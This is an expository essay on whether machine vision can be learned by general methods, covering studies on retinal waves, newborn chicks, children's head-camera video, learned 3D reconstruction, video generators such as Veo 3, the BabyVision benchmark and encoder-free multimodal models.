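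But an animal that has never seen anything may still have learned from activity in its own retina. During early development, retinal cells fire in spontaneous bursts that spread across the retina in waves. Neighbouring points tend to fire together, which is all the three-fibre neuron needed to find its neighbourhood. Mice whose waves are less orderly have trouble tracking moving stripes, and their neurons have disrupted receptive fields (the part of the image that a neuron responds to).

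Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested how much structure the waves could provide. They generated up to 160,000 frames of retinal waves using a simulator with settings for chicks. They then trained small transformers, without labels, to give similar codes to frames within the same 300 milliseconds and different codes to frames further apart. Pandey and colleagues chose transformers because even an untrained convolutional network responds to edges, so they couldn't have used one to find out where that response comes from.

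They then looked for three features of newborn animals' visual systems:

- **Edges in the early layers.** They presented lines at ten angles and checked whether lines at similar angles received similar codes.
- **Shapes in the later layers.** They presented 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and checked whether the network grouped them by shape or by colour.
- **Larger receptive fields in later layers.** They measured which pixels affected the units in each layer.

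The transformers developed all three features only after training, and training on more waves made each feature stronger. The result for shapes is the least convincing. The untrained networks grouped objects by colour, and they may have stopped simply because waves of nerve activity have no colour.

Genes build the retina that produces the waves, so Pandey and colleagues overstate their case when they present their results as a test of whether the newborn visual system could develop without genes to instruct it. The waves are training data that evolution has selected, much as Meta's researchers selected the pictures for DINOv3. But this is a very compact way to pass on knowledge of images, because a genome that specifies how activity spreads across a sheet of cells doesn't have to specify a filter for every angle at every position.

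Faces seem a better candidate for a specialised circuit, because people and monkeys have regions of cortex that respond mainly to them. Zador reports that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them at first sight. In 2017, however, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not develop face regions or look preferentially at faces, although they had regions for other categories and normal maps of visual space.

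The two findings about preference conflict, and both come from small numbers of animals. The missing regions are more informative, because a face region that grew from its own inherited plan should have appeared even without experience of faces. An inherited interest in faces could still help build the region, since a baby that looks at faces more often gets more training data about them, but the processing itself appears to need experience.

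### Chicks that have seen one object

Newly hatched chicks allow a direct comparison of animals and networks, because researchers can control everything a chick sees. In experiments by Justin Wood's group, a chick hatches in darkness and is moved to a chamber where the only object is an image on a screen. The chick treats this object as its mother. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that chicks could recognise their object from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart. Similarity between the images, measured at the retina or in a model of V1, couldn't account for this.

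That looks like strong evidence that chicks hatch with knowledge that networks lack. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this by giving networks the same views the chicks had. The chicks spent their first week with one object that turned through 60 degrees. In the second week, that object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall, and the researchers measured which one the chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new viewpoint ranges, even though changing the viewpoint could alter the image more than changing the object.

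For the networks, the researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a camera that moved like a chick's head. At ten frames per second, that is a little over two hours of video. They trained transformers on these images with the same task as in the later study of retinal waves, using frames close together in time instead of the cropped and recoloured copies that people usually design. All the transformers recognised the object from a new viewpoint at least as well as the chicks did, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones.

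Two details make this less impressive than it sounds. The networks went through the video 100 times, or about 222 hours of viewing, while the chicks' week had only 168 hours, including sleep. More importantly, Pandey and colleagues trained an added final layer on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then tested it on the twelfth. No chick received labels or saw its object from 11 ranges before the test. The result shows that two hours of video of one object can teach a transformer useful codes, but not that the transformer would solve the chick's problem by itself.

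*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) compared convolutional networks with 35 chicks and concluded that both learned features that stay the same across large changes in an object's appearance.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a harder comparison, in which artificial agents also had to develop the behaviour. They moved around a virtual chamber and learned by reinforcement, without people telling them which object to prefer. Only some of them imprinted on their object, unlike the chicks, and the study concludes that "a large gap still exists" between the two. It attributes the gap to the chicks' learning mechanisms, which steer them towards useful solutions, while the machines' don't. Part of the gap may therefore come from what chicks want rather than how they process images, since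 an animal born eager to follow something gets good views of it.

Chicks also need the right input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. If chicks inherited a routine for recognising objects from their outlines, the drawings should have been enough.

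### Two hundred hours from one child

The nearest equivalent for human vision is video from cameras that three children wore on their heads. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes the recordings, which cover one or two hours per week from the age of about six months to two and a half years. Nobody posed the scenes or aimed the camera, so the recordings are much closer to unframed video than Instagram is.

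Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on each child's video and compared them with networks trained on other material. They froze each network and tested its codes on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining things, mostly by training one extra layer with labels. The table gives the average score as a percentage of what a network trained on all of ImageNet achieved:

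| Training material | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |

The scores varied a lot between tasks, so small differences in the table mean little. But training on one child's video closed well over half of the gap in scores between networks with random weights and networks trained on ImageNet. Without labels, the networks had also begun to group pictures by category, so that pictures of dogs tended to get similar codes, as did pictures of birds, vehicles or food, whereas an untrained network grouped pictures mostly by colour.

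Most of these networks were transformers whose position codes started out random. Orhan and Lake also trained a convolutional network, which did about as well as the medium and large transformers, so once again building in the layout of the image made little difference. The training task used altered copies of each frame, however, so it involved more human design than the chick studies, which relied on time alone.

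The networks focused more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did and were worse at recognising an object against a new background. A network trained to complete half-hidden pictures could continue the rough outline, colour and texture of an object but struggled with details such as a dog's legs. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet also focused less on objects, so the cause of these weaknesses may be a lack of varied scenes rather than missing knowledge about objects. Child S's recordings cover less than 2% of the roughly 11,000 hours that a child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees by the age of two and a half.

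However, more hours of video alone may not close the gap. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the material but raised the score by only half a point. Video is also very repetitive. At five frames per second, Child S's recordings contain about 3.5 million frames, but they were about as useful for training as 130,000 ImageNet photographs. A network watching a recording also can't choose where to look, pick things up or turn them over, as children do.

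Children also hear people talk about what they see. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of Child S's video, together with transcripts of the speech the child was hearing. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The parents' speech served as rough captions, though it wasn't intended as training data. The test covered only a few dozen familiar words, and a two-year-old understands far more.

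### Cortex-like responses without training

When brains and trained networks respond to pictures in similar ways, some of the similarity may come from the network's architecture rather than its training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in 2025 with networks that had not been trained on images. They fitted weighted sums of each network's outputs to the responses of monkey and human visual cortex, and checked how well the sums predicted responses to new pictures. Convolutional networks did surprisingly well if each layer had many filters and the network pooled neighbouring positions. Adding more units helped other architectures much less.

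*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) makes a related comparison between networks and brain scans of people. If V1 responds almost identically to pictures of a dog and a wolf but very differently to a picture of a van, a network that resembles V1 should do the same. The study compares how V1 and the network respond to every pair of pictures and calculates a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. An untrained convolutional network scored 0.053 for V1, and the same network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022.

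Both numbers are tiny, so neither network captures much of what the scans measured. The untrained network named only 10% of pictures correctly, compared with 75% after training. In a later visual area that responds to objects, the study found no clear difference between the trained networks and the untrained one, though in other work larger trained networks seem to have an advantage there. A setting that normalises the network's activity also differed between the trained and untrained versions, which could have affected the comparison.

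Even so, the two studies suggest that convolution captures something real about early visual cortex. Evolution may have produced much the same layout as the engineers did, which isn't very surprising, since research on the visual cortex partly inspired convolution. But a network can resemble V1 without being able to see. Without any training, random filters that cover small neighbourhoods respond to edges, but a network with such filters can't tell a cat from a lorry.

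### Learning from scratch with built-in assumptions

Debates about brains often conflate starting with random weights and starting without assumptions. A convolutional network learns from scratch, in that its initial weights contain no information about images, but it has a strong inductive bias even before training because its architecture builds in locality and equivariance.

An online exchange about whether the human cortex learns from scratch turned on this point. One participant, who knew the neuroscience well, doubted that it does. Edges have been around for as long as eyes have, so why would evolution make every animal discover them again? The other participant replied that learning from scratch and carefully designed biases are perfectly compatible. Inherited knowledge can enter a learner in several places, and only one of them is the starting weights:

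| Where the knowledge enters | In animals | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Perhaps some preferences for edges | Weights from earlier training |
| Layout | Routes from the eye that keep neighbours together | Convolution, patches |
| Learning rule or task | Linking views that follow closely in time | Matching altered copies |
| Training data | Retinal waves, a chick's urge to follow an object | Selected photographs |

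The doubter answered that knowledge can easily be moved from one row to another. A learning rule could, for example, set every weight to its adult value in its first step. The brain would then start with random weights and have all its adult knowledge a moment later. Similarly, a suitable choice of weights turns a fully connected network into a convolutional one. This seems right, so the claim about random weights is almost empty unless one also asks how much information the layout, the rule and the data contain.

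It is also unclear when a brain starts learning. Synapses form and disappear while the retina is already producing waves of activity, so growth and learning overlap. An animal may learn some of its preferences for edges if we count learning from the first wave, but those same preferences are innate if we count from birth or from when the eyes open.

To avoid choosing a date, the defender of learning from scratch asked whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like a learning algorithm. The doubter agreed that it might. Such a program could probably reach much the same state as a brain without the shortcuts that evolution put into the cortex, though perhaps more slowly. Those shortcuts may be essential for an animal that has to escape a hawk in its first week, but a machine can train for longer before anyone relies on its vision.

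## How far learned vision now reaches

If machine vision needs designers, they should be hardest to replace with learning where they understand the problem best, which is probably in geometry. Light travels in straight lines, so exact laws connect a scene to its photographs. Programs based on those laws were reconstructing buildings from tourists' photographs before AlexNet existed.

### Reconstructing a scene by hand-written geometry

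Three-dimensional (3D) reconstruction starts from several photographs of a place and works out its shape and where the camera stood for each picture. COLMAP, the standard classical program, does this roughly as follows:

1. It finds distinctive points in every photograph, using SIFT or something similar, and matches the points that look alike.
2. It uses the matches to work out where each camera stood and which way it pointed.
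3. It triangulates each matched point, which means finding where the lines of sight from the cameras meet.
4. It shifts all the cameras and points slightly, so that the points land as close as possible to where the photographs show them. Researchers call this step bundle adjustment.

As an example of triangulation, suppose two cameras with focal lengths of 1,000 pixels stand 0.1 metres apart and face the same way. A point that is *X* metres to the side of a camera and *Z* metres in front of it lands 1,000 × *X* / *Z* pixels from the centre of the image. *X* differs by 0.1 between the two cameras, so the point's position in the two images differs by 100 / *Z* pixels. If the program measures a shift of 20 pixels, the point is 100 / 20 = 5 metres away. A shift of 19 pixels would give about 5.3 metres. A point 50 metres away shifts by only 2 pixels, so an error of one pixel can double the calculated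 distance.

That calculation requires the cameras' positions, which the program usually has to find first. Two photographs of *n* matched points supply 4*n* numbers, because each point has two coordinates in each photograph. The unknowns are the points' positions, which take 3*n* numbers, and the movement from one camera to the other, which takes five. Three of those five describe the rotation and two describe the direction of travel. The distance travelled can't be determined, because a room and an exact half-size model of it can produce the same photographs. The program therefore needs 4*n* to be at least 3*n* + 5, so five matches can be enough if it knows the focal length.

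There are always some wrong matches, for instance when a building has rows of identical windows. If half the matches are wrong, a random set of five is entirely right about once in 32 tries. The program calculates a camera movement from each of many random sets and keeps the movement that agrees with the most other matches. With 145 tries, it has a 99% chance of drawing at least one set with no wrong matches.

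These steps need no training examples, but they do need a scene that stays still, has distinctive points and appears in overlapping photographs. Blank walls, mirrors and moving crowds cause problems.

### Networks that output the geometry

DUSt3R, which Shuzhe Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses the order of the classical steps. It is a transformer that takes two photographs, without any information about the cameras, and outputs a 3D point for every pixel of both, in the first camera's coordinates. The points are then used to find matches, because two pixels whose points nearly coincide show the same spot. They also determine the second camera's position, since each point from its photograph must line up with its own pixel when seen from there. For larger sets, DUSt3R processes the photographs in pairs, and a separate calculation fits the results together.

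VGGT, by Jianyuan Wang and colleagues (2025), can process hundreds of photographs in one pass. Its layers alternate between exchanging information within each photograph and across all of them. Depth Anything 3, released by ByteDance researchers later that year, uses an ordinary transformer with almost no changes for geometry. It predicts a line of sight and a depth for every pixel, which together locate a point in space. If the line starts at (0, 0, 0) and runs in the direction (0.5, 0, 1), a depth of 4 puts the point at (2, 0, 4).

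LVSM, by Haian Jin and colleagues (2024), uses no 3D description. It takes a few photographs with their camera positions, plus one new position, and outputs the picture a camera would take from the new position. Its squared pixel errors were 29% to 55% smaller than those of earlier methods, an improvement of 1.5 to 3.5 decibels on the usual measure.

| System | Input | Output | Where people's geometry remains |
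|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP | Overlapping photographs | Cameras and points | Every step |
| DUSt3R | Two photographs | A 3D point for every pixel | Output format, training labels |
| VGGT | One to hundreds of photographs | Cameras, depths and points | Output format, training labels |
| Depth Anything 3 | Any number of photographs, with or without camera positions | A depth and a line of sight for every pixel | Output format, training labels |
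| LVSM | Photographs with camera positions, and a new position | The picture from the new position | Camera positions |

The VGGT paper compares several methods on sets of ten photographs, picked at random from video tours of houses. The score, out of 100, rewards small errors in the relative positions and directions of the cameras:

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Classical pipeline with learned point matching | 45.2 | about 15 seconds |
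| DUSt3R | 67.7 | about 7 seconds |
| VGGT | 85.3 | about 0.2 seconds |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | about 1.8 seconds |

Learning clearly does better here, but the test favors it. Ten random frames may hardly overlap, and point matching is weakest when there is little overlap. The reference answers came from classical programs run on the whole video, so the test measures how closely the network can reproduce those programs' results from only ten frames. The last row shows that hand-written geometry still improves the answer once the network has provided a good first guess.

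Networks started further behind in measuring surfaces precisely. On a standard set of scanned objects, DUSt3R's average error was about 1.7 millimetres, while the best specialised methods, which are given the exact camera positions, reach about 0.3 millimetres. VGGT reduced the error to about 0.4 millimetres without those positions.

Much of the geometry that people removed from the program is now used to produce the training labels. For tourist photographs of landmarks, COLMAP produced the labels for DUSt3R and VGGT, so these networks learned partly from a hand-designed program. Other labels came from depth scanners and computer-generated scenes. A depth scanner measures distance without matching points between photographs, so a network could in principle learn the same task without COLMAP.

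These results support the view that the learning method reaches the second grade of generality, which covers any visual task on natural images. Very similar transformers can learn to name objects, outline them and measure a room, if people retrain them with suitable labels. A trained VGGT is much closer to the first grade, because it can do only a handful of related geometric tasks and can't identify the objects in a room.

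### Whether a robot needs a 3D model

LVSM raises the question of whether vision systems need an intermediate 3D description. In *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision*, Sitzmann predicts that systems that act in the physical world will soon stop using one. He thinks that vision researchers have applied Sutton's lesson to their algorithms but not to their representations, and that a point cloud is the sort of clever human idea Sutton warned against.

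Sitzmann asks readers to imagine having a perfect 3D reconstruction of the room they are sitting in. A robot would still need another program to decide what to do with it. The complete system turns images into actions, so the reconstruction is only an intermediate step. People chose that step, he says, because learning the whole path from images to actions used to be intractable. He also rejects Marr's starting definition of vision as knowing what is where, because it doesn't specify what the output should be. It is much easier to check whether a robot has emptied the dishwasher.

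Sitzmann's best evidence comes from generating new views of a scene. Two of his students built a video generator, History-Guided Video Diffusion, that produced new views of house tours "almost as an afterthought". He thought they looked far better than the output of any 3D-based algorithm he had worked on. Such generators often still need camera positions from COLMAP or a learned equivalent, but he reports that his lab has since trained a view generator without any multi-view geometry.

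This is good evidence about generating images but weaker evidence about controlling robots. A generated view can look right even if the table is five centimetres too far left, but a gripper relying on that view would miss the cup. Sitzmann himself knows of no clear demonstration that people can easily turn video models into robot controllers.

*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a 3D vision laboratory at Brown University, argues that objects have positions and shapes that people can measure, so 3D is not a hand-crafted idea like the grammars linguists made up. The reply distinguishes these properties from the ways of recording them, such as meshes and point clouds. It compares reconstruction to a CT scan. The scanner calculates the volume from X-ray projections, and people who work with scans treat that volume as raw data.

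Sitzmann could accept all this and still be right. Air temperature is measurable too, but that doesn't mean every robot should estimate it. His claim depends on whether a network acts better, or learns from less data, when people train it on explicit geometry.

There is some evidence that vision models can learn from less data. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, trained on fewer than a million objects, and DUSt3R and VGGT trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds. One model for CT scans trained on only 150,000 examples. By comparison, image generators train on billions of pictures, and DreamDojo, which predicts what a robot will see, trained on 44,000 hours of video.

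These numbers count different things. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 points contains about 79 million numbers, as many as 522 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. By that count, 150,000 scans equal 78 million photographs. The networks also do different jobs, and an image generator has to cover everything from cartoons to galaxies. In its reply, Brown University admits that DUSt3R and VGGT probably benefited from earlier training on ordinary pictures, and that the advantage of 3D data still needs to be measured properly. The claim is plausible, because a depth label gives the network information it would otherwise have to infer from many views, but the comparison can't show how large the advantage is.

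The two sides also have different uses in mind. Brown University's reply lists precise measurement in engineering, virtual reality and the study of animal behaviour, where a person wants the geometry itself. Sitzmann agrees that people may need 3D files to design an engine part, but he would first train a general model on raw data and then adapt it to produce them. Their real disagreement is about robots. The reply argues that no amount of video from a single camera contains enough information about contact to teach a robot hand fine manipulation.

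Some researchers have moved towards Sitzmann's position without giving up 3D. Han (2026), in *From 3D Vision to Multimodal Intelligence*, writes that 3D "is not intelligence" and that research on it should move into unified models that handle several kinds of data.

### Asking a video generator to see

A network that generates video has to predict what things will look like as they move, so it may learn many visual skills without labelled examples. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, using Veo 3, a video generator from their employer, Google DeepMind. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no training for the task.

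Veo 3 received a picture, which it used as the first frame, and a written instruction, and then generated an eight-second video of 192 frames. For edge detection, for example, the instruction asked for the edges to turn into black outlines and the objects to fade away. The resulting frame is an edge map, like the output of the filters people once wrote by hand.

Wiedemer and colleagues tried 62 tasks in this way, with 12 videos for each, and judged the results themselves. The tasks included sharpening a blurred photograph, finding the dalmatian in a well-known picture of black blotches, showing which objects float, and removing objects from a pile in a physically plausible order. They took one success in 12 as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate close to 12 in 12 as a sign that it is reliable. One success is weak evidence of an ability, since a model whose output varies a lot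 may succeed by luck.

They also measured seven tasks more carefully. The table shows four of them, scored on the best of ten attempts:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing edges | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised network |
| Outlining objects | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image editor |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | around chance for Veo 2 |
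| Solving mazes of 5 by 5 squares | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The outlining score is the area shared by the model's outline and the true one, divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 85, the score is 85 / 115, or 0.74. The test used 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects, and SAM 2, a network built for outlining, still did better than Veo 3. Some of Veo 3's edge maps lost marks because they included details, such as individual leaves, that the human-drawn maps left out.

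Scoring the best of ten attempts makes a big difference to the results. If each attempt at a maze had an independent 14% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.86^10). A score of 78% is therefore compatible with a model that usually fails. This is less of a problem for mazes, because a simple program can discard any path that crosses a wall. For edges and outlines, choosing the best attempt requires the correct answer, which a user wouldn't have. The outline score in the table also used the best frame of each video.

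Veo 3's results on the remaining tasks were uneven. It could complete visual analogies in which an object changes colour or size. But when the object was reflected or rotated, the model scored below the one in three expected from guessing, so it must have been repeating the same kind of mistake. It beat both Veo 2 and Nano Banana by a wide margin at completing symmetrical patterns, but the wording of the instruction could change its first-attempt score by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. It also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door.

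Some of Veo 3's skill may not be visual. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudokus. They found that a Google language model couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. It did better than Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but worse on 9-by-9 mazes.

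A model tested "zero-shot" may also have seen similar things in training. Veo 3 outlined objects better when the instruction asked for a green background (a score of 0.74) than a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because green screens are so common in video. Line drawings and solved mazes are probably common too. Veo 3 may therefore handle so many tasks partly because people film and draw so many things, much as DINOv3's skill depends partly on which photographs were chosen to train it.

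Even so, a single set of weights handled edges, outlines and mazes without anyone designing separate processing for each. This suggests that an early, unreliable version of the second grade exists in the stricter form that Kreiman's test requires, where one trained network has to do every task. There are also hints that this ability extends beyond ordinary pictures. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a study in which video generators outlined organs in CT scans and predicted how the scans would change over time. But a CT slice is still a grid in which neighbouring points belong together, so this is not evidence for the third grade, which includes data whose layout is unknown.

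Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to replace most specialised vision networks once they are cheap and reliable enough. They point to the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, released within about half a year of each other, and to the way general language models replaced separate programs for translation and summarising. Generating a video currently costs more than running a specialised network. For a task such as reading bar codes, cost may remain an obstacle even after video models are accurate enough.

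### Questions for small children

Most people who ask an AI model about a picture use a multimodal language model, which takes in text and images and answers in words. These models can do well on picture tests without seeing much. In one study, a model answered 42.9% of the questions correctly in MMMU, a well-known university-level test, without the pictures.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, therefore built a test that depends as little as possible on language and knowledge. They took 22 kinds of puzzle from textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12, such as spotting the odd one out, following a line through a tangle and counting the blocks in a stack. From about 4,000 candidate pictures, they kept 388 questions on which two independent experts agreed. The table shows some of the scores they published in January 2026:

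| Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find the same one | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The best model was about 20 percentage points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, while people got all of them. On another line-following task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. Scores for single tasks are rough because each task has only about 18 questions on average, which makes one question worth almost six percentage points.

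Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack basic visual abilities. The models might instead lose the information when they put it into words. A person can follow a tangled line with a finger without describing where it is, but a model that reasons in text has to refer to each bend in words. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image and video generators, which could draw the route or circle the answer on the picture. The generators showed promising gains on following lines and spotting small differences, but remained unreliable overall. Having to use words therefore probably explains some of the models' failures, but not all of them.

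Standard transformers may also be badly suited to tasks such as following a line, as Teney and colleagues found with their small puzzles. Following a line takes many small steps, and one wrong turn at a crossing leads to a wrong answer.

But the January scores are already out of date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, published in July 2026, gives these results for newer models:

| Model | BabyVision, with Python |
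|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

In six months, the gap between adults and the best model on BabyVision shrank from 44 percentage points to less than four. The claim that BabyVision proves AI models can't do what a toddler can is based on the models of January and is now out of date.

However, the two sets of scores may not measure the same ability. In July the models could write and run Python programs, and the paper on BabyVision describes no such tool. A program can enlarge part of a picture or compare two parts exactly. If a row of pixels in a spot-the-difference puzzle has the values 4, 7, 7, 2 and the matching row has 4, 7, 3, 2, subtracting them gives 0, 0, 4, 0, so the third pixel differs. Such a program works like a simple hand-designed vision method, except that a learned model wrote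 it.

Moonshot AI reports BabyVision scores only with Python, but it reports scores both with and without Python for ZeroBench, a set of deliberately difficult picture questions. With five attempts at each ZeroBench question, Claude Fable 5 rose from 23% to 46% when it could use Python, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 17% to 35%. Python could therefore also account for much of the improvement on BabyVision. This matters to someone who wants to know what the network itself can perceive, though not to a user who only wants the right answer.

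Training on similar puzzles may have helped too. Chen and colleagues released the test in January, and had also collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds to see whether training on them helps. Training a model on many such puzzles could raise its score without improving its vision much on other tasks. The July results don't show that anyone did this, but because it is possible, new kinds of puzzle are more informative than old ones.

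One such test is PerceptionBench, an in-house Moonshot AI set that covers the most basic perceptual skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with 59.7%, followed by Kimi K3 with 58.5% and Claude Fable 5 with 57.2%. These scores look more like the January results, but Moonshot gives no human score, and some questions may be hard for people too. Moonshot also isn't independent, since it built both the test and Kimi K3, and several of its researchers worked on BabyVision.

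This evidence gives strong but incomplete support for the second grade of generality. With a programming tool, a single trained model can solve most of BabyVision's puzzles, and it can also read charts and solve mathematical problems from diagrams. It would still fail Kreiman's test if a questioner could reliably find simple questions that it gets wrong, and the PerceptionBench scores suggest that this might be possible. These tests provide no evidence about the third grade, because every picture in them has its pixels in the right order.

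## What the answer implies for routes to general artificial intelligence

General methods can learn most of vision, so anyone building a human-level AI has less reason to leave it until last than if people had to design it by hand. Researchers have tried developing vision and other abilities in several orders. They disagree about how well a machine needs to see before it can reason, and about whether people should design the learner at all.

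### Putting human vision off

In 2002, Yudkowsky advised AI programmers to discard the human senses at first, or to use them only as inspiration. He thought human vision was a poor place to start because it is enormously complex, needs a lot of computation, and suits a world that a young AI doesn't have to understand. Nobody knew enough about it to copy it, either. Yudkowsky wanted to put the AI in a small simulated world and build it a sense to match. He suggested three such senses, from easiest to hardest: one for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and one for computer code.

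Each sense would start from true information about its world. A camera above a billiard table delivers a grid of brightness values, and most of the work of seeing is recovering the balls from that grid. A simulator already stores every ball's position and speed, so it can pass them on directly. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might gain something by learning to reconstruct its surroundings. But he expected that if one programmer both degraded the data and wrote the code to repair it, the two steps would cancel out, taking a lot of effort and adding little intelligence.

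He didn't think an AI could do without senses, because early researchers had tried that and failed, and because in his theory a mind forms its concepts from sensory patterns. The sense for code should let the AI perceive two versions of an algorithm as the same thing, much as people see the same chess pawn when it tips to one side. For example, two programs that look different can both compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program can find the sixth number by calling itself to find the fifth and the fourth, while the other can keep the last two numbers and add them repeatedly.

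The forum post *Sensory modality for code* tries to work out what a sense for code would do. It starts with a robot soccer program whose camera looks down on the field. The program finds unusual pixels, groups them into coloured shapes, groups the shapes into robots and locates each robot. It discards the robots' texture because a player doesn't need it. The equivalent for code might replace groups of instructions with boxes labelled with what the instructions do. The author got stuck on the labels, which require separating what code does from how it is written.

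Part of this difficulty is mathematical, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. This does not necessarily rule out a sense for code, because Yudkowsky wanted one for the kind of code that people actually write. He thought a sense that worked equally well on all possible code would probably be extracting the wrong information.

Go and code did turn out to be good early subjects for AI. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, received the positions of the stones instead of a picture of the board. After learning only from games against itself, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Language models learned to write code. But AlphaGo Zero learned its own features with a convolutional network, and language models process code as they do any other text. Yudkowsky's advice to skip reconstructing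 the world has therefore held up better than his plan to have programmers design the features.

### Language first, with images added

Text was the simple early world that led furthest, and it wasn't on Yudkowsky's list. A language model cuts text into fragments called tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. To add images, designers turn patches of each image into lists of the same length, so the main network, or backbone, can process patches and words together.

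Most models process image patches with a vision encoder, a separate transformer, before passing them to the backbone. People usually train the encoder beforehand, for example to match pictures with captions. An encoder-free model has only one layer, or a few small ones, between the patches and the backbone. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours contains 588 numbers. If the backbone uses lists of 2,048 numbers, a single layer needs about 1.2 million weights, while an encoder often has several hundred million.

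*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists current models with and without a vision encoder. Kimi K3 has an encoder, which Moonshot AI trained from scratch together with the backbone. Google's Gemma 4 comes in an encoder-free version, as did Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, but the later Inkling 2 Small has an encoder with 292 million weights.

The encoder is the largest part of these models that handles only images, so removing it tests how much of its work one general network can do. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage to having an encoder. With or without one, ten times as much computation lowered the average prediction error by about 11%.

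*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared encoder-free models with models that used a pretrained encoder. Both did almost equally well on text. On material with images, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation at the largest budget the researchers fitted, but the gap was shrinking as budgets grew. If the fitted curves continue, it would close at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. It would close sooner for science diagrams, where the text supplies much of the information, and much later for describing photographs.

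The encoder-free models' error on images fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Training counted only errors in predicting text, so the weights that process images could improve only to the extent that the text predictions depended on their output. While the processed image patches contained nothing useful, the network made little use of them. In one layer of a model with eight billion weights, images received 22% of the attention before the sharp drop in error and 65% after it.

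Brown and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They trained every part from scratch on the same data and counted the computation for all stages of pretraining. The table shows models with a backbone of 1.7 billion weights, each trained with 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP:

| Design | All picture questions | Reading text and charts in pictures | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with 0.4 billion weights | 44.4% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
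| No encoder | 39.0% | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| No encoder, backbone larger by 0.4 billion weights | 38.8% | 25.1% | 51.4% |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion image-only weights in the first eight layers | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion image-only weights in the last eight layers | 35.1% | 23.3% | 49.8% |

Making the backbone larger didn't help with images, but adding the same number of weights early in the network, for images only, closed the gap. So images benefit from some processing of their own, though it doesn't have to happen in a separate encoder.

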